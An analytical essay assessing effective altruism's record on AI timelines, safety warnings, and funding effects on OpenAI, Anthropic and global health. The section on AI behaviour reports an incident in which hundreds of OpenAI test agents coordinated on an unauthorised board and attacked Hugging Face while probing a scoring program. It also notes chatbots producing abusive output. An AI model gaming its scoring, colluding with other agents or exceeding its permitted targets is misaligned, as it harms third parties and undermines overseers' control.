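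Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later measurements. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200 per cent. As a result, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

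A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times the computation that trained GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. At 3.6-fold annual growth, developers would reach that level in about 22 years, around 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, they would reach it in about 12 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13 years, so that figure accounts for nearly all of the difference.

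Cotra started from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months. She assumed that halving would take longer for transformative AI, about two and a half years, partly because researchers could aim directly at the image benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted this and warned that such a complicated model might depend on one or two rough guesses.

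Eliezer Yudkowsky had also expected AI sooner than Cotra did in her report. He thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a new approach first. He seems to have been right about the timing but, so far, wrong about the reason, because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected.

Astral Codex Ten calls the report's date about twenty years too late. That verdict is premature because it compares the report with newer forecasts, many from the same community. John Crox put the measured growth rates into an updated version of the model and got 2030 instead of 2043, but 2030 is also a forecast. For now, it is certain only that an important input was wrong. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the method as a way to set rough limits on the date. It is more reasonable to expect a range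 from such a model, but many forecasters now think the most likely dates are ones so early that the report gave them less than a 10 per cent chance.

By 2022 Cotra had changed her mind, and gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. According to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, her main reason was that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world, even if it couldn't yet do other sciences. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters predicted. But companies had found fewer commercial uses for language models than she expected, which made her slightly more sceptical, though this was before ChatGPT came out later that year.

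The community's most detailed forecast therefore underestimated the speed of AI progress, though critics usually accuse the community of overestimating it. The error may also have affected funding. Nick Beckstead relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports when he gave AGI only a 20 per cent chance by 2043.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

"AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was much bolder. In it, AI companies automate coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

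The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at around $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead, but the group judged that the top American companies were within two months of one another.

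The authors have an obvious interest in a good grade, but they averaged the predictions by category because seven of the fifteen were about computing power. Averaging all fifteen individually would have given a more flattering figure of 75 per cent.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of the increase may come from dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks. The update also acknowledged new misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies were probably less secure than the scenario assumed.

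A broader test is a survey that asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. They were a reasonable sample of people who worry about AI, although not all were effective altruists.

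| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert reference = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
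| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The community has predicted AI benchmark scores well, but it has been poor at predicting how much money AI companies would make or how worried the public would be. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about how far AI is from replacing a human worker.

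Cotra came third in the survey, but she notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated almost every benchmark and underestimated revenue, predicting only about $17 billion. Her forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too cautious. In January she expected that by December the best AI system would be able to complete about half of software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, an estimate that already looked too low by early March.

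Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) judged in August that AI was reaching the milestones its author had set 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. AI systems had solved the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome she had given about an 80 per cent chance. But no AI system had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

Some forecasts of AI progress were much too fast. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also lists a forecast that gave a 60 per cent chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025, but none did. These forecasters don't speak for effective altruism, but Ben Garfinkel remembers many longtermists believing around 2017 that AGI would probably come soon.

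People who worry about AI also dispute one another's timelines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 only about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. Kokotajlo's group moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One would expect people who respond to evidence to revise in both directions, but the revisions also mean that their forecasts at any one time deserve only modest confidence.

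### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a more direct comparison with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, in which participants worked alone at first and later in teams that mixed the two groups. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

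The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1 per cent, and the median expert at 6 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. Months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

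By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened:

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
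| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly these four results favor the experts depends on whether they are independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities would show that the experts' view made the full set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' view did. But the same improvements in language models led to all four, and if they amount to one observation, the ratio is only about two and a half. Four questions about one technology are also a small sample, and across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

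The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term catastrophic risks. So neither people who feared AI nor people who dismissed the danger can claim that the best forecasters agreed with them.

Correcting the superforecasters' view of AI progress wouldn't necessarily persuade them either. In 2023 they already thought dangerous systems were more likely than Joseph Carlsmith did, but they were more confident than he was that people would contain the damage, which no benchmark measures.

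Estimates of catastrophe are also hard to discredit by waiting to see what happens. Cotra gave a 0.5 per cent chance to AI systems permanently escaping human control by the end of 2026. Suppose a critic says 0.005 per cent. If no escape happens, Cotra will have given that outcome a 99.5 per cent chance and the critic 99.995 per cent, so it will be almost no evidence about which of them was right.

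*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Philip Tetlock co-wrote, proposes reciprocal scoring as a partial substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes. It rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say about questions that have no answer yet. This gives them a reason to take the questions seriously, but if the whole group shares a mistake, the method rewards them for predicting that mistake.

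### Warnings about how AI systems would behave

The Economist's leader, reprinted by the Hindustan Times, says many recent safety incidents resemble frightening scenarios from old effective altruist blogs. The best case for checking this claim is the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

METR investigated the break-in and published its findings that August. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

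In 2016, before anyone had built a capable language model, Karnofsky gave the example of a system that tampers with the sensor that supplies its reward. The agents' attention to the scoring program is strikingly similar. He didn't predict when this would happen or which systems would do it, but he did identify why they would, which makes his warning more specific than a general fear of robots.

The rest of his example fits less well. His system went on to stop anyone from switching it off, while OpenAI contained its agents. OpenAI had also asked the agents to attack computers as part of a hacking test, though not to attack Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that capable agents will ignore limits in pursuit of a score, but much weaker evidence that AI systems will want power over people.

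Other warnings have done worse, or can't be judged yet:

| Warning | Record by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems will misunderstand vague instructions because human preferences are too subtle to learn | Mostly wrong, as Garfinkel suspected |
| One system will suddenly become far more capable than all the others | Has not happened. Several companies have had models of similar ability |
| A system will behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong | No known case on a large scale, but a system that was deceiving people successfully would not be a known case |
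| AI-generated propaganda will become a powerful political force | Weaker than expected |

The warning about propaganda came from Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like". In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander praises the post for getting most things right. A headline on Second Thoughts quotes an "AI 2027" author conceding that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared. Kokotajlo predicted that other advances would come later than they did. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022.

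"AI 2027" also made predictions about misbehaviour. Some were easy, such as that AI models would often flatter their users, which they already did. It also expected no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. That was wrong, or at least unlucky, because in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample, since users had prompted only some of the behaviour.

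The most important claim about behaviour is that advanced systems will have goals their developers didn't intend and will hide them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade whether a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Researchers could grade this sooner if they learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings, but they can't yet do so reliably.

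### "The AI people have been right a lot"

Dylan Matthews left the 2015 conference at Google worried that AI was leading effective altruism astray. He now thinks he was plainly wrong. In his 2026 essay, *The AI people have been right a lot*, he explains that he had expected computer scientists, banks and insurers to react if such a large change was coming, and because they weren't reacting, he assumed there was little to worry about. Karnofsky had made a similar mistake before 2014. Matthews now believes these institutions are worse at predicting the future than he thought, or have less reason to try.

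He also distrusted any argument that required a lot of imagination. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were testing them, but an AI system that outsmarted people seemed entirely different. He still thinks such speculation often fails, and cites the Extropians' failed predictions. But he now has much more trust in the people who expected transformative AI. When they predict something that sounds absurd, such as economic growth of 30 per cent a year, he remains very sceptical but hears them out.

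As evidence, Matthews names people he met in 2015. Chris Olah later helped to found Anthropic and the field of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how AI models work internally. Amanda Askell shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research. He also praises Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, for their predictions about 2025. Wildeford came 14th in the survey of 421.

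Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, which funds much of this community, but he had to admit in public that he had been wrong. A bigger problem is how he chose his examples. He says he doesn't remember everyone he spoke to at the conference, and the people he does name became prominent. Someone who told him in 2015 that AGI would arrive by 2020, and then left the field, would be much easier to forget. Two of his three examples were not yet working full-time on AI safety, so their careers are better evidence that they were open-minded than that they forecast well in 2015.

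Readers disputed the essay on the EA Forum. One wrote that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous AI a familiar idea decades earlier, so effective altruists deserved little credit. But these films didn't usually lead people to change careers, and effective altruists were unusual in believing that AI might become this powerful within their own working lives. Another reader on the sceptical side, who had once dismissed AI as unimportant, recalled finding it ludicrous that the biological anchors report expected AGI by mid-century, but now thought the report's forecast had been too slow.

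Success at predicting what AI systems can do is no guide to whether they feel anything, so another reader went too far in wanting to extend the same trust to people who think AI systems might be conscious. The same caution applies to estimates of extinction, which is why Matthews's argument is a good reason to listen to the community's warnings but a weaker reason to adopt its probabilities.

### Method, talent or selective memory

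The community's successes may have come from its method of writing down probabilities and following measured trends. Following trends explains much of the success. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that continued each existing trend, and the biological anchors report did best where Cotra stayed close to the data. Anyone could have extended the same trends, so the community's contribution may have been its willingness to believe the results when they sounded strange.

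A few talented people could also account for much of the record. Cotra and Kokotajlo come up often, and both have published their reasoning and admitted their errors. But when hundreds of people make forecasts, a few will do well by luck. If luck explains their success, most of them should do closer to average in later years.

Selective memory has probably helped too, because people quote predictions from old blog posts that came true far more often than those that didn't. One writer on the EA Forum compares holding unusual beliefs to picking shares. The stock market is often wrong, but an investor who once noticed this may still lose money by betting against it again. By the same reasoning, having been right about deep learning is a poor reason to reject expert opinion on everything else.

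The collapse of FTX is the community's clearest failure of judgement outside AI. Leading effective altruists knew Sam Bankman-Fried personally, and the staff of his Future Fund had an unusually strong reason to ask whether his money was sound. Two months before their funder went bankrupt, they published careful probabilities for events as distant as 2100. If the community's methods produced good judgement in general, they should have helped here. Professional investors also lost money on FTX, so effective altruists were not unusually foolish. But they can't use their record on AI to claim unusually good judgement about people, companies or power, and much of AI safety now depends on judging those things.

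The community's failure to spot the fraud at FTX doesn't show that its AI forecasts were bad, because spotting fraud requires different skills from studying trends in computing. But it does make specialised knowledge a more likely explanation than superior reasoning for any success the community had on AI. People who spent years reading about AI while most others ignored it could do well on AI and no better than anyone else on cryptocurrency.

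To separate these explanations, independent researchers could collect every dated prediction about AI from the community's forums up to, say, 2020, including the forgotten ones, and score them against simple trends. If the full record were much worse than the famous examples suggest, that would point to selective memory. Researchers could also test the method by giving members and equally well-informed outsiders the same questions, ideally including some unrelated to AI. Repeating this test every year would show whether the same few people kept scoring best.

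Sceptics, as well as people who warn about AI's behaviour, need to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

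Some sceptics have made their own predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027, and that nothing "particularly scary" will have happened. People will disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in counts as scary, so such predictions need exact terms. The tournament has a clearer test, which is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

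## Has the emphasis on AI done good?

To judge what effective altruism's emphasis on AI has achieved, one has to estimate what would have happened without it. The effect may differ for AI safety research, the speed of AI development and the movement's older causes. The growth of AI safety is by itself weak evidence of the movement's influence, because some people would have started working on AI's dangers anyway as AI became more prominent.

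### A larger field

About 400 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2022, roughly 300 of them on technical research. By September 2025 there were about 1,100, with some 600 on technical work and 500 on policy, advocacy and forecasting. The count adds up rough staff estimates for 113 organisations. It misses many university researchers and Chinese groups and overcounts some broad institutes. For example, it includes 25 people at one Cambridge centre, though perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work is relevant.

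Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from funders linked to effective altruism. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects early estimates that all spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017 and that the movement alone spent about $40 million on it in 2019. The funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave 72 per cent of that, or 67 per cent excluding a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks.

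Governments and companies also fund some of the field. The British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation employed about 135 of the 1,100 people. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employed about 110.

The training programme MATS is a good example of what early money could do. According to Coefficient Giving, it first funded MATS in 2019, with a grant of $250,000, when the programme was a side project of some students linked to a Stanford group. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Few other donors would have paid for this in 2019, so the grant probably made a large difference.

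The 80 per cent figure exaggerates that difference, though. MATS admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and people that strong might have entered the field without it. MATS could check this by comparing the careers of applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected.

Effective altruists almost certainly made the AI safety field larger in 2022 than it would have been without them. Their effect on its present size is harder to estimate, because ChatGPT brought in many people who might have joined without effective altruism. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, an AI safety fellowship, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field the year before.

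### What companies and governments use

Some of this work has reached the people who build and regulate AI. METR and Redwood Research together investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who now leads safety work at the American government's AI standards centre.

AI companies differ widely in how much testing they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a wide range of tests and works with outside testers. The index gives xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for overall safety. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute, so it isn't fully independent of the movement.

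Even widespread testing doesn't prove that AI has become safer. The Hugging Face break-in began during one of OpenAI's own tests, so in that case the test created the danger. Companies' internal records would provide better evidence. Independent researchers could use them to check how often a worrying test result led a company to delay or change a model.

### The OpenAI grant

The most serious charge against effective altruists is that they helped start a race to build AGI, leaving less time to make it safe. Critics often begin with Open Philanthropy's (2017) recommendation of $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit.

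Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through its partnership with OpenAI than through the research its money would fund. Holden Karnofsky would join the board, visit about once a week, and argue for alignment research and for studying future policy problems. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the leading organisations openly trying to build transformative AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only worked on the risks. It also hoped that a close relationship with a leading company would make safety research more respectable.

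Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI more than it had given in all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must be benefiting from a respected funder's endorsement instead.

Whether the money mattered depends on what else OpenAI could spend. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors. The grant pays for 30 experiments:

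| OpenAI's other money | Chance of success without the grant | Chance with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $1 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

OpenAI's founding backers had pledged $1 billion, but the company later said it received only about $130 million in donations, so the middle row is closest to its situation. The example still overstates the effect if other donors would have replaced the grant, or if investors would have accepted more modest results. Defenders of the grant think that without it, either OpenAI would have created its for-profit arm before 2019 to raise money sooner, or its other donors would have given more.

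The board seat gave Karnofsky influence. When Elon Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four directors. In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to review whether the partnership was concretely changing what OpenAI did. According to a second-hand account, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thought it had made a difference but could not give examples because of confidentiality agreements. Outsiders therefore know that the grant gave OpenAI money and an endorsement, but not what safety improvements it achieved.

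### Anthropic's founders and investors

Effective altruists were much more important to Anthropic. Moore notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took Giving What We Can's 10 per cent pledge as a student. Amodei also advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI, which he and several colleagues left before founding Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led a funding round that raised $124 million that year, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied most of the $580 million raised in 2022. People linked to the movement therefore provided more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's early money.

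Anthropic's founders argued that somebody would build powerful AI anyway, so it was better for a company that cared about safety to be among the leaders. They also thought researchers needed the most capable models to study their dangers. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and says it held Claude back to avoid speeding up the field. It released Claude less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

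This defence works only if Anthropic behaves better than the company that would have taken its place. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon over mass surveillance, but the Future of Life Institute lists it among the companies that banned military uses of their models and then gradually reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026.

Warnings about AI may also have encouraged people to build it. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the idea, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted Altman's company to stop, which gave Altman a motive for saying this, but Altman was also well placed to know why OpenAI began.

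The main counter-argument is that other people would have built the same systems. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. *Transformer* observes that training a language model then took only a handful of specialised chips, which a university could afford. This makes it very likely that somebody would have built large language models eventually, but it doesn't show when. If effective altruists brought the present systems forward by even a year, safety researchers lost a year of preparation, though they also got capable models to experiment on sooner.

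There is strong evidence that effective altruists helped found a leading AI company, but only weak evidence on whether they sped up AI overall. Historians could improve the weaker evidence by interviewing founders and investors and examining AI companies' records from 2015 to 2023. They could establish who else had offered money, and which decisions to train or release a model were responses to a rival.

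### Safety research that improves products

Some safety research has also made AI more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, published a way to train a system towards a goal that nobody can write down exactly. People look at two results, A and B, and choose the better one. A separate program called a reward model learns to give each result a score, r, that predicts their choices:

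chance that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the program predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The main system then learns to produce high-scoring results. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons.

OpenAI later used this method, known as learning from human feedback, on language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT.

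Jacobin argues that human feedback, interpretability research and "thinking traces" (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) have failed to align AI but have greatly improved its performance. This criticism is partly fair for human feedback. The method rewards whatever people like, including flattery, but it also taught models to follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests, which is part of what alignment researchers wanted. The other two examples are weaker. Companies developed thinking traces mainly to make models more capable, and interpretability has had no comparable commercial success. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

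Funders can't solve this problem by avoiding all research that companies find useful, because companies are unlikely to adopt a safety method that makes their products worse. Funders could ask researchers to train the same model with and without a new technique, then measure how much the technique improves safety and how much it improves commercially valuable skills. Funding a technique that mostly improves those skills would be a poor use of money meant for safety.

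### Is AI safety still neglected?

Manifund's estimates for its listed funders add up to about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times their 2025 total and about 200 times what the whole field spent in 2017. If nothing else had changed, an extra dollar would now do about a third as much good as in 2025, and one two-hundredth as much as in 2017, on the logarithmic curve that 80,000 Hours favours.

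Researchers can now experiment on capable systems, and the danger may be closer. But these changes would have to make AI safety work about 200 times as valuable for an extra dollar to do as much good as it did in 2017. The 2026 total may be too high. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its AI safety grants by November. It also includes a $200 million target that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has since removed from its website.

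AI companies have far more money than these donors, but they spend it on very different things:

- **Building AI.** This includes chips, data centres and research to make models more capable.
- **Product safety.** Companies try to stop their models from giving offensive or dangerous answers or helping criminals. They have good commercial reasons to do this, because customers and regulators punish failures.
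- **Preventing loss of control.** Researchers look for ways to detect hidden goals in AI systems, restrict what the systems can do and keep them possible to switch off. Everyone would benefit from this work, so a company that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that the people who focus on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. She thinks spending on them looks negligible compared with spending on more powerful systems.

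Published research is another possible measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries it, but warns that it is doubtful how well publications reflect what companies spend. A company that publishes its safety research and keeps its most profitable methods secret will look more devoted to safety than it is. The best remedy would be for companies to report their spending on each kind of work, using the same definitions, and let auditors check the figures.

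AI safety is therefore much less neglected than when Karnofsky made it a priority, but work on preventing loss of control still appears to receive very little of the companies' money. Independent research still depends on a few donors. Coefficient Giving's share of the money in Manifund's list should fall to about 54 per cent in 2026, but some apparently separate funders share its donors. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Coefficient Giving has said that other donors could correct its blind spots.

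### A shortage of people who can lead

Coefficient Giving was making grants faster, but it wrote in September 2026 that staff time was the main limit on how much more it could achieve, because it had more promising projects than people to work on them. To use its staff's time better, it was making larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It also launched Project Tailwind to find people who could start ambitious organisations, and singled out the staff of AI companies as possible founders.

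Finding founders also takes time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving team says that developing strategy and headhunting take far more staff time per dollar than its other ways of making grants. The team had to close a call for proposals to make room for this work.

AI safety mainly lacks experienced people who can choose projects, manage researchers and start organisations, so the field can be short of people even though many of its fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Another fellowship for beginners won't quickly produce people with that experience. The shortage also makes the next billion dollars likely to do less good than the last, unless Project Tailwind succeeds.

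### What happened to global health and animals

Global health funding has not fallen in absolute terms. Moore's estimates imply that funders other than Coefficient Giving more than doubled their global health giving, from about $330 million in 2024 to $700 million in 2025. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion for the full year.

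When Open Philanthropy announced a commitment in 2023, GiveWell did not expect the support to continue past 2025 (GiveWell, 2025). Coefficient Giving instead promised $175 million for 2026 and in July raised this to $1 billion, almost as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. Some of this money went towards a $276 million grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Coefficient Giving (2026) described as its largest grant ever.

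AI is part of the reason for the increase. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it expects much more money for global health in future, though this depends on the value of "some extremely volatile assets". It also thinks AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries will need less aid later, which is a reason to give sooner. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) takes the volatile assets to be AI wealth and warns that the movement's two largest funders now depend on the same source. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge, so health charities that expand because of it could face cuts if AI companies lose value.

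Growth in global health funding doesn't rule out displacement, because the funding might have grown even more without the spending on AI safety. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. GiveWell's charities have needed $7,600 on average to save a life, so that money could have saved about 46,000 lives. The real number would probably be lower, because the charities would have run out of their cheapest opportunities. Even so, it would be large, and AI safety work has to do more good than saving those lives to justify the spending. But much of the other money for AI safety came from donors such as Tallinn, who might not have given to global health.

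There is less evidence on animals. Moore's shares imply that the movement gave about $200 million to animal causes in 2025, but he gives no comparable share for 2024. Coefficient Giving says it is significantly increasing its giving to farm animal welfare in 2026. It also claims that its work has improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, mostly by persuading companies to treat them better. There is no sign that animal causes lost funding, but ruling that out would require yearly totals for each cause since about 2015.

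If the emphasis on AI has drawn resources away from other causes, the loss is most likely in people, who are harder to replace than money. Staff at 80,000 Hours expected its focus on AI to bring fewer newcomers to effective altruism. GiveWell's research team still more than doubled in the four years to 2025. Nobody has counted how many people left or never entered other causes because of AI. The movement could survey the same people every year, including those who leave, and ask health and animal charities how many qualified applicants they get for each job.
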